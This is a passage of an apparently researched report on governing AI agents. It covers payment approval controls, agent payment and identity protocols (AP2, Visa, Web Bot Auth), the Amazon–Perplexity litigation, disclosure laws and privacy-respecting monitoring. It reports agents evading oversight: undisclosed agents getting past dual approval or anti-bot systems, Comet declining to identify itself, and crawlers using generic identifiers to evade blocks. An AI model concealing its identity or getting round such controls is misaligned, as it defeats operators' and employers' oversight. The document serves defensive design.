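5. Call the supplier on a number Acme already had and confirm the new bank details.

An agent running in each person's browser could get past the first two checks, because the two actions would come from different laptops and ordinary sessions. The approval times and a conversation with Dana would then matter more. Acme can also stage the fraud in a test copy of the finance system and see which checks detect it.

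Giving the assistant separate accounts for preparing and approving would make it visible but wouldn't restore the control. Two copies of one agent reading the same email are likely to make the same mistake. The finance system should refuse all approvals from agents, or at least those for new suppliers and changed bank details. It could send these to Dana's phone for her to approve with a passkey, on a screen the agent can't operate.

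The approval screen also has to show the payment that will actually go out. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, gives two examples of how dual approval can fail even without an agent. The approvers may see a screen that doesn't match the payment file sent to the bank, or the recipient's account may change after they approve the bill. The paper's design ties the approval to a hash of the payer, recipient, amount and other details, so any later change to the payment invalidates the approval.

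In the same design, an agent can make payments within set limits, but paying a new recipient or a higher amount requires biometric approval from a person with independent authority. This would stop the assistant in the example if Dana reads what she approves. The paper describes a vendor's architecture and isn't evidence of how often such a system prevents fraud.

### Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

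A mandate is a signed record of what someone has authorized an agent to buy. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to record these authorizations. In April 2026, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each starts "open", with limits on a future purchase, or "closed", for one exact purchase. (AP2's earlier documentation uses the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.)

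Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy printer toner for no more than $200 while she is away:

1. The agent writes two open mandates with her limits. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A trusted screen shows Ana the limits, and she approves and signs them. The software behind this screen must not use a language model, because the agent itself could be the attacker.
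3. The agent finds toner for $180. The shop sends back a signed checkout with the items and price.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, so they can't serve for a different order.
5. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the signatures and her payment limits, and gives the agent a payment credential for this purchase.
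6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against its own checkout and Ana's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If Ana is present, she can instead approve the finished $180 checkout herself, and the closed mandate then carries her signature rather than the agent's. An investigator can therefore tell from the record whether a person approved the exact purchase or only the limits.

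In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes, check the signatures and match the receipts to the mandates. If everything agrees, the mandates are evidence of what Ana approved and what the shop sold, but they don't show whether she understood what she was approving. The agent writes the mandates after interpreting her request, so she may have signed "any toner under $200" when she needed toner for one particular printer.

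The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the verifier relies on Ana's own credential or on a list of trusted agent providers, both of which AP2 allows. If it relies on the list, the shop has to trust that the provider obtained her approval properly. Even Ana's own credential, like a DPoP key, doesn't show whether a person or a program used it.

The current version of AP2 does not cover several matters, including how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another and how companies resolve disputes. It is also designed for shop checkouts, while Acme pays most suppliers by invoice. A mandate records one user's consent, so Acme would still need its own rule about a second approver. Lumar's *AP2*, a page from the website-testing company, described adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026.

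### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's protocol addresses the different problem of how a shop can tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. Developers register their agents with Visa, which lists each agent's public key in a directory. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe how Cloudflare checks an agent's requests for a shop. Each request carries a signature, a validity period, a number that must not repeat and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare fetches the agent's key, checks the other three items and then verifies the signature. A copied request fails because its number has already been used.

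According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows that the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. With the customer's consent, the agent can also send information that identifies them, and it may include payment data. This information links the agent to a cardholder, but it isn't a signed statement from Ana that she wanted toner for under $200.

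| | AP2 | Visa's protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the main signature covers | A purchase or the limits on one | One request to a website |
| Who signs | Ana, then the agent if she is away | The agent |
| Evidence of Ana's consent | Her approval of the purchase or its limits | A link to her as a customer, if the agent provides one |
| What remains open | Whether she understood what she approved | Whether she authorized this particular purchase |

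A shop could use both, with Visa's signature to recognize the agent and a mandate to check its authority. The industry is still connecting these systems. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a way to give shops, card networks and banks proof of what the user approved. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on efforts to make the competing protocols work together. In October 2026, EMVCo, which maintains chip card standards, was developing a framework for sharing what a customer had authorized. Shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

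An undisclosed agent can avoid both protocols by paying with Ana's saved card in her browser, so the shop receives an ordinary order with no mandate or agent signature.

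## Agents that arrive from outside and whether they must identify themselves

A website's operator can't scan the computer that an outside agent runs on. The operator can check the session for signs of automation, with the error rates described earlier, or rely on the agent to declare itself. Suppose Acme runs a portal where suppliers submit bills and check payments. One supplier, Harlow Paper, has an agent that logs in each morning with a clerk's account.

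### Three ways to declare an agent

The simplest declaration is a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that identifies the browser or program sending it. Harlow's agent could send "HarlowAgent", and Acme could search its logs for that name. But any other program can send the same string. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) notes that the string is a voluntary convention and that many studies have found malicious scrapers (programs that copy web pages) using false ones.

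An honest agent may also look like an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. A Chrome-like user-agent string is therefore weak evidence that anyone is hiding an agent.

An operator can also publish the range of network addresses its agents use. Addresses are harder to fake than strings, but many agents run on rented cloud servers. The cloud company lists those servers' addresses as its own, and the agent's operator lists some of them too, but it is hard to tell from either list which business is renting the server. Buying a dedicated range is expensive, and its previous users may have left it with a bad reputation. If Harlow's agent runs on the clerk's laptop, it uses the office's address,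 which the agent's maker can't list in advance.

The third option is to sign each request cryptographically. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard for automated visitors, does this without requiring any earlier contact between the operator and the website.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Suppose Harlow's agent wants to check whether Acme has paid bill 1042.

1. The company that operates the agent generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
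2. The agent assembles a short text from parts of its request. The text has to include Acme's domain name or the full address of the page, and the address of the key directory. It also contains the times at which the signature was created and expires, a fingerprint of the key, and the tag `web-bot-auth`.
3. The agent signs this text with the private key and adds three headers to the request. `Signature-Agent` gives the directory's address, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, and `Signature` holds the signature itself.
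4. Acme's server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key that matches the fingerprint. It can store the key, so later requests don't need another download.
5. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if any signed part has changed. The server also rejects a signature that has expired.

The check can also be inconclusive, for instance when the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise websites to record such a request as "unverified" and treat it as neither a pass nor a failure.

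The minimum signature covers Acme's domain but not the page or the content of the request. Someone who copied the signature from the agent's payment query could attach it to a new bill on the same portal until it expired, though they would still need the clerk's login. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that agents also sign the page and the type of operation. To protect the content, the agent has to sign a hash of it. Visa's protocol for shopping agents also includes a number that must not repeat, which is optional in Web Bot Auth.

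The website recognizes the operator by the directory's address, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its identity. It publishes the new key next to the old one and later removes the old one. Removing a stolen key from the directory is also the fastest way to cancel it, but each website may keep accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires.

Local agents are harder to fit into this design. An agent in its maker's cloud can keep its private key on the maker's servers, but an agent on the clerk's laptop needs either a key on the laptop, where someone could copy it, or a connection to a server that signs each request. Giving each user a separate key would let websites track that user, so Meunier and Major suggest keys that represent a company or a role.

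Web Bot Auth uses a standardized signing method, but its rules for applying that method to automated visitors were still a draft in September 2026, when an IETF working group's version replaced Meunier and Major's individual draft. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The same post reports that Cloudflare already verifies these signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, and that an Amazon employee co-wrote a related draft on registries of agents.

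### What a signature proves, and what its absence doesn't

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from a particular directory signed parts of the request. It lets Acme recognize the same operator in later requests and apply a rule to it. It doesn't establish that the operator is honest, that the agent is harmless or that Harlow authorized the request. An operator that Acme blocks can set up a new directory and return under another name. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

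A missing signature doesn't show whether a session belongs to a person or an agent. Suppose the portal has 1,000 sessions a day, 100 of them by agents, and 60 of those agent sessions are signed. That leaves 940 unsigned sessions, 40 by agents and 900 by people. If Acme treats all 940 as people's, it misses the 40 by agents, and if it treats them all as hidden agents', it is wrong about 96% of them. Acme can exclude the 60 signed sessions from its search, but it has to examine the rest by other means.

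### Which products declare themselves

The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) covers 30 products. Most had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI, and only seven published stable user-agent strings and address ranges. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers. If Harlow built its agent with one of these tools, Harlow would be responsible for telling Acme about the agent.

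Developers also disagree about whether website rules for bots apply to agents that work for a user. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. For six products in the index, developers explicitly promised that their crawlers respect it, but agents that carry out a user's task often ignore it. The makers of Browser Use advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". For 16 products, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or access methods.

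Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, ignores robots.txt when it fetches pages for users, and defends this by saying its assistants "work just like a human assistant". It publishes user-agent strings for its crawler and for these fetches, but Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identifiers to evade blocks.

### Amazon sues over an assistant that didn't identify itself

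Comet includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The Assistant carries out those instructions in the user's own browser.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for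 Now* (2026) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity, while the case continued, from using AI agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold before it took effect.

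Amazon could cite as precedent a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. If Perplexity was likewise entering Amazon's computers, its users' consent might not have been enough to authorize its access.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon through the user's own computer and that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed it, which distinguished the case from Power Ventures. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

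The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that they also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

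### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, and sent the case back to the lower court. It limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts before it. It didn't rule that agents have a right to conceal what they are, or decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

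The result might differ for other kinds of agent. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that courts may now examine how much an agent's maker helps its users, and that at some undefined point the maker could become the one legally responsible. The maker seems more exposed to liability when the agent runs in its cloud, because the maker's computers connect to the website.

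On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The accusation matters because the August ruling applied only to the facts then before the court. Amazon has also shifted its emphasis from hacking law to contract law, which the footnote left open to it.

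Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violates the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords or payment methods. According to Constantin, Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

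### Should a user's tool have to identify itself?

According to Constantin, Amazon says apps that shop for customers should "operate openly" and stay out of any store that doesn't want to take part. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery services, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, since it complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

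Security is another argument for requiring agents to identify themselves, because a website may be unable to tell a customer's agent from an intruder's bot in a stolen account and needs to respond to them very differently. Goldman accepts that website operators need some power to keep hostile visitors out, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

Developers and civil-liberties groups reply that the customer already has permission to use the site and should be free to choose the tool. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Perplexity, and those who joined it included Firefox developer Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, also supported Perplexity, out of concern that liability might deter journalists and researchers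 from using the automated tools they depend on.

The dispute is hard to settle because platforms can use identification to block agents. Amazon would have used the string it wanted to identify Comet's sessions and then block them. A developer who expects this has good reason to leave the string out. Platforms have a strong case for knowing what is using their service, particularly where money is involved, but a weaker one for blocking every agent they recognize.

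Acme can separate the two on its own portal. It could require suppliers' agents to sign their requests and let signed agents check payments without solving a CAPTCHA, which would give Harlow a reason to declare its agent. It could allow only people to change bank details. Acme could put the signing requirement in the portal's terms, although Goldman warns that if many websites do this, people may break a contract simply because they didn't look up each site's rules.

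### Legal duties to disclose an agent

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the broadest current disclosure duty. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Under the timetable adopted with the Act in 2024, this duty took effect on August 2, 2026.

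US state laws are narrower. The table compares three of them, as enacted, with Article 50.

| Law | Who must disclose | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system's provider, through its design | The system interacts directly with people and it isn't obvious that it is AI |
| California's bot law (2018) | Whoever uses the bot | They would otherwise be deceiving someone about its identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote |
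| Utah's AI disclosure law (amended 2025) | A business that uses generative AI with consumers | A consumer clearly asks; some licensed professions must disclose without being asked in high-risk interactions |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | A business that uses a chatbot or similar technology with consumers | A reasonable consumer might think they are dealing with a person |

Article 50 has no general exemption for workplaces, so it can apply inside Acme. If an agent answers Ben's chat messages under Ana's name, Ben is interacting with an AI system, and the agent's provider should have designed it to let him know. The provider is usually the company that sells the agent, but it may be Acme if Acme built the agent for its own use. The duty is less clear for a general-purpose browser agent, whose maker may say it is intended to operate websites rather than talk to people. If Ana asks a chatbot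 for a draft and sends it herself, the AI isn't interacting directly with Ben.

The same agent could open bill 1042 in the finance system without triggering the duty in Article 50(1), because it isn't interacting with a person when it does so. The article protects the people an AI system deals with. It doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website's operator or leave its name in a log.

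The state laws apply to even less of what happens at Acme. Utah's and Maine's protect consumers, and California's covers public-facing websites and apps. It also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or substantially all automated. Ana's account wouldn't meet that definition if she did most of the work in it herself and an agent handled a few bills.

Acme therefore has to set its own rule for agents in its ledger, ticketing system and code. This is easier for Acme than for Amazon, because Acme can write the rule into its staff policies and supplier contracts.

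## Choosing monitoring that respects privacy

A rule that agents must identify themselves does little unless Acme can check whether staff follow it. Most ways of checking also record what Ana does when no agent is involved, so Acme has to weigh how much each method improves detection against how much it reveals about her.

### Monitoring methods from least to most intrusive

| Method | What it adds to detection | What else it can reveal about Ana |
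| --- | --- | --- |
| List of installed tools | Packaged agents, such as Claude Code | Other software she uses, such as a screen reader, which suggests a disability |
| Connection records | Home-made scripts that contact a known model service | When she works, and visits to the websites of a clinic, a union or a recruiter |
| Action logs | What her account did, and sometimes whether a program did it | Her pace, mistakes and working hours |
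| Typing and pointer traces | An agent working in her own browser | Her typing rhythm, her breaks and possibly a health problem |
| Prompts and screen contents | Whether a model chose an action | Private messages, medical questions, passwords and other people's data |

This order is a judgment, though the available survey figures fit it. Research commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), found that 70% of the public would consider it intrusive for an employer to monitor them. Personnel Today's *Workplace monitoring guidance* reports that 77% considered screenshots or webcam footage intrusive, compared with 47% for records of timekeeping and access. The highest figure, 83%, was for monitoring personal devices, which is a good reason to keep any scanner off Ana's home computer.

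How much a method reveals also depends on how Acme uses it. A list of installed tools reveals much less if the scanner reports only AI tools, and so do connection records if they contain only known model services. But records of packet sizes can reveal almost as much as prompts do. Canale and Soulis cite a study that used the lengths of encrypted pieces of text to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

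Acme has to keep the ledger's action log anyway, so checking the log's agent fields intrudes little on Ana's privacy. The larger risk is that a manager will later use the same log to rank clerks by speed.

Typing and pointer traces are the best evidence when an agent works inside Ana's browser, but Acme doesn't need to keep them in full. The detector that Choudhary and colleagues tested still worked with only two measures of mouse use. Code on the page could calculate those two numbers, send them to Acme and discard the rest. It wouldn't need to record which keys Ana pressed. But if Ana disputed a flag, nobody could replay the session to check it.

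Reading prompts and screen contents can settle cases that other monitoring can't, such as whether Ben's nightly script is an agent. But Acme could often find out by asking Ben to show them the script.

### The tests in EU and UK law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all of these records if Acme can link them to Ana. The UK has its own version with largely the same rules. Under both, Acme needs a legal basis for monitoring. Canale and Soulis expect employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems, though public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks. Consent is seldom a valid basis because employees are rarely free to refuse.

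ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* divides the legitimate-interests basis into three tests: purpose, necessity and balance.

Acme has to define what the monitoring is for. "Find unapproved agents that can change payments" is specific enough to test, but Acme can't collect data just in case it proves useful. A written policy also has to match what managers do. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer bans personal calls but overlooks a few of them, so it can't use the ban to justify monitoring. Acme would similarly have a weak case if its managers had praised Ana for work they knew an unapproved agent had done.

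Monitoring must be necessary, so Acme has to use a less intrusive method if one would achieve the same purpose. The ICO describes an employer that responds to late starts by giving managers access to webcam images of remote workers. This probably breaks the law because the employer could have checked login times and asked workers about any discrepancy. Similarly, Acme should compare the ledger's log with its registry of agents before it records anyone's typing.

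Even necessary monitoring can be disproportionate, meaning that its harm to staff outweighs the employer's interest. The balance depends partly on how much privacy staff reasonably expect, and they expect more at home. Acme has a stronger case for monitoring the form that changes bank details than for monitoring every page Ana opens.

The GDPR separately requires Acme to collect only the data it needs for its purpose, known as data minimization, and to tell staff what it collects and why. If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for people, Acme must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting. The ICO gives keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing. In the assessment, Acme describes the monitoring, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out how to reduce the risks. If Acme can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator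 before going ahead.

For email and chat, ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* advises employers to look at network data before content. An employer that needs more can use that data to decide which messages to check. ICO is reviewing this guidance after a 2025 change in UK law, so details may differ later. This order suits Acme's search for agents because the program that sent an email is usually better evidence than the email's wording.

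Staff also have rights after the monitoring starts. Ana can request her data, object to the monitoring because of her particular situation, and challenge an inaccurate result. Acme would need to explain what a detector recorded clearly enough for her to respond.

Secret monitoring is rarely lawful. The UK Information Commissioner's Office allows exceptions, such as when an employer suspects crime or gross misconduct and telling staff would undermine the investigation. A senior manager has to authorize the monitoring, which should be narrowly targeted and as brief as possible. An employer might meet this standard if it suspects someone of using an agent to approve fraudulent payments, but not if it only suspects them of using one to summarize bills.

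### A French fine for tracking inactivity and taking screenshots

France's data protection authority, CNIL, applied these rules when it fined a real estate company €40,000 in December 2024. According to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*, the company used software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 to track their working time and evaluate their productivity at home. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that the software recorded a period of inactivity when someone didn't use the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes. The company also used two cameras to continuously record pictures and sound in work and break areas.

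The software sorted websites into productive and unproductive and regularly took screenshots. Hogan Lovells explains that CNIL found the system violated the principle of data minimization because it amounted to almost permanent surveillance. According to Enforcement Tracker, the GDPR articles cited in the decision include those on legal basis, information for employees, security and impact assessments.

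The case was about productivity, and Acme's goal of protecting payments is easier to defend. But an agent detector that recorded pointer activity all day and took screenshots would collect much of the same data. A different goal wouldn't by itself make that much data necessary.

French law permits some close monitoring of workers. CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its tracking of workers. In December 2025, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and held that some of the real-time productivity tools were lawful, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports. The outcome depended on the particular measurements, so Acme should assess each type of data separately.

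Data protection law can also support giving agents their own accounts. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists shared user accounts among the security failings that CNIL sanctioned in 2025. CNIL wasn't discussing agents, but an agent that signs in with a person's account creates a similar problem.

### Works councils and the main differences in US law

In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must inform and consult its works council, the body that represents employees, before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. It must also tell each employee about the system beforehand. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils more power by requiring their agreement to technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. An agent detector would probably need this agreement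 even if Acme had no interest in anyone's performance, because German courts look at what a system can monitor.

UK employers have no equivalent general duty, but the ICO says they should seek the views of workers or their representatives and record a reason if they don't. Staff can also improve the monitoring design by pointing out habits, such as pasting invoice numbers, that a detector might mistake for an agent's.

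US law gives private employers more freedom, as no general federal law requires them to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages, but it has exceptions for consent and certain business uses, so employers commonly have staff accept a written monitoring policy. Federal labor law also restricts spying on union activity.

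State laws add some protection. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require private employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law, which covers employees of many larger businesses, limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate and gives them the right to see and delete some of their data.

Acme might therefore be able to record prompts lawfully in a New York office after giving proper notice, but in Paris notice would be only one of several requirements. A company with offices in both places will probably find it simpler to design one system that meets the stricter rules.

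### When typing patterns count as biometric data

Under the GDPR, data is biometric if it results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioral characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Typing rhythm can meet that definition, and the UK's ICO classes keystroke monitoring as behavioral biometric data when a worker is identifiable from their "unique manner and rhythm of typing".

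Stricter rules apply when an organization uses biometric data to identify someone. It then needs an additional legal ground from a short list. These rules could apply to a recording or not, depending on whether Acme uses it to identify someone.

Suppose Acme's detector flags any session where the gaps between key presses vary by less than one millisecond. It compares Ana's typing with a threshold that applies to everyone, and the result doesn't identify her. The measurement is still personal data because Acme stores it with her account, but the stricter rules for biometric data probably don't apply.

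Now suppose Acme builds a profile of how Ana normally types and checks each session against it. That system tests whether Ana is the person typing, so the stricter rules probably do apply. A personal profile may seem fairer to someone who types unusually, but it requires a more sensitive record. That record might also reveal changes in her health, since researchers have used typing patterns to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease.

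A system that stores the full timings is harder to classify. Acme may intend only to look for software, but someone could later use the stored data to recognize Ana. Calculating a few general measures in the browser and deleting the timings would reduce that risk.

US state laws define biometric data differently. California's definition includes keystroke patterns that contain identifying information. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but doesn't mention typing.

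### How Agent Detector limits what it collects

Agent Detector gets by without typing traces, prompts or screenshots. It reads information that Windows already keeps and sends nothing over the network during a scan. Several choices limit what it records:

- For an agent's history folder, it records when the folder last changed but doesn't open the conversations inside.
- It keeps only the server's name from a model address and only the name of a setting that holds an API key.
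- It removes recognizable passwords, keys and tokens from the commands it records.
- It ignores connections made by browsers, so it doesn't build a list of the websites Ana visits.

The detector briefly reads some secrets because, to find a model address, it has to read a program's settings in memory, which may include API keys. It filters out the keys before it saves anything. Acme has to trust that this filter works, but the filter is easier to check because the code is public.

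The design does well on data minimization because Acme can learn that Ana has an unapproved agent without learning what she asked it. But eight scans a day over 220 working days could produce about 1,760 time-stamped records for one laptop, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that such findings form a timeline of when someone works with an agent. Acme could keep only the first and last dates on which the detector saw each tool, and delete the hourly entries once any investigation ends.

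Whether Acme needs hourly scans depends on what it is looking for. A daily scan is enough to find most installed tools. Hourly scans improve the chance of catching a script while it runs, although they still miss many short-lived agents. Acme could limit hourly scans to laptops with access to payments, since they would be harder to justify for staff who handle nothing sensitive.

The on-screen notice helps with transparency, but it isn't enough because Ana sees it only after the detector has scanned her laptop and found something. Acme has to explain the system to all staff before the first scan. When Ana ticks the box, she acknowledges the information but doesn't consent to the monitoring.

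The silent field study that Canale and Soulis propose needs the same preparation, as well as consultation with the works council where the law requires it. Their proposal includes these steps, and the study would report only total counts for each tool.

The optional report for administrators isn't anonymous either, even though it leaves out names, because it lists tools by laptop and a laptop usually belongs to one person. Canale and Soulis advise companies to treat the report as personal data and assume that the system needs an impact assessment.

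Agent Detector could therefore meet the European tests, but to comply, Acme would still have to justify the scans, inform and consult staff, restrict who can see the findings and set a date for deleting them.

### What a permanent agent identifier can reveal

If agents identify themselves, Acme needs less monitoring of this kind, but identification also creates a privacy risk. Suppose Ana has a personal agent that always presents the identifier agent-5521. It orders medicine from a pharmacy, asks a lender about a loan and books a visit to a divorce lawyer. If the three businesses share their records, or sell them to the same data broker, the identifier connects all three tasks. Once the pharmacy has a delivery address, all three records can be traced to Ana, even if none of the businesses knew her name at first.

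Cookies and email addresses already allow some of this tracking. An agent's identifier could reveal more because people may delegate tasks from every part of their lives to the same agent.

South and colleagues want each authorization to have a unique cryptographic link to the digital identity of the person who granted it, which could be an email account, a company account or something stronger. The link helps a service hold someone responsible, but using the same identity everywhere also lets services compare records.

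A permanent identifier for invoice-agent is useful inside Acme because auditors need to follow its work across systems. Outside companies rarely need to do that, so Acme can use different identifiers with its suppliers.

### Four ways to prevent linking

**Use a different identifier for each service.** OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already supports this. One method in the standard computes

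identifier = SHA-256(service ‖ account ‖ salt)

The salt is a secret value that the login server keeps. The pharmacy always sees the same identifier for Ana's agent, so it can recognize a returning customer, but the lender sees a different one. If the agent misbehaves, the pharmacy can report its identifier to the login server's operator, who can find the account.

The operator can still see every service the agent signs in to. The services can also match records by delivery address, payment card or request time. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for an assistant's work and personal tasks, which would also let a service reject an attempt to use work documents on a personal form.

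**Selective disclosure** lets an agent reveal only the facts a service needs. Suppose Acme issues its agent a credential with four facts: Acme employs the owner, the owner is Ana, the agent may order paper, and its limit is $500. Acme combines each fact with a random salt, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. When the agent orders from Harlow Paper, it reveals the facts and salts for the employer, the permission and the limit. Harlow recomputes those three hashes and checks Acme's signature. Harlow can't feasibly work out Ana's name from the remaining hash, because it can't check a guess without the salt.

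The signature can still act as an identifier if the agent shows the same credential to several suppliers. Acme can issue a batch of credentials with new salts and keys and have the agent use each one once. Some newer signature methods instead let the agent prove that it has a valid signature without showing it.

**Limit the number of requests without identifying the agent.** A website may only want to stop one visitor from sending thousands of requests. Anonymous rate-limited credentials, a design developed at the IETF, make this possible. The agent obtains a credential containing a secret number m, which the issuer never learns. Suppose the credential allows 100 requests to a website per day. For each request, the agent picks an unused number i from 0 to 99 and computes a tag:

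T = (m + i)⁻¹ · H(c)

H(c) is a point on an elliptic curve, calculated from a text c that names the website and the day. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that its credential is valid and that i is in the allowed range. The proof doesn't reveal m or i. The 100 tags look unrelated, so the website can't tell that they came from one agent. A 101st request would have to reuse a value of i, so it would produce a tag the website had already seen.

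This protects privacy better than separate identifiers do, but it makes investigations harder. If one of the 100 requests is fraudulent, the website can't use the credential to find the others or the person responsible. The credential is much better suited to reading public pages than to changing a supplier's bank details.

In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't already received a credential from it. The holder then uses a zero-knowledge proof to open an account. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and the websites and the issuer can't link the pseudonyms even if they combine their records. A person keeps the same pseudonym on each website, so someone who is banned can't simply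 return with a new account.

South and colleagues would combine this with delegation. Ana could prove that she is a person and authorize an agent to act for her, and the website could verify that the agent has a real person behind it. They argue that this could let agents into online spaces that would otherwise have to exclude all automation.

### Exclusion and lending

A website that requires a personhood credential shuts out people who can't get one. Some people lack identity documents or a suitable phone, and others can't or won't submit to a face scan. An issuer could also refuse someone by mistake or for political reasons. Several issuers would give people alternatives but weaken the limit on accounts per person, because one person might obtain five credentials from five independent issuers.

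A ban on agents can also exclude people who, as South and colleagues note, use agents because they can't take part directly. If Ana had an injury that stopped her from typing, a website that required proof of human typing would exclude her even though she was a real customer with a valid credential. Letting her declare her agent would solve this, as long as the website didn't then give her worse service.

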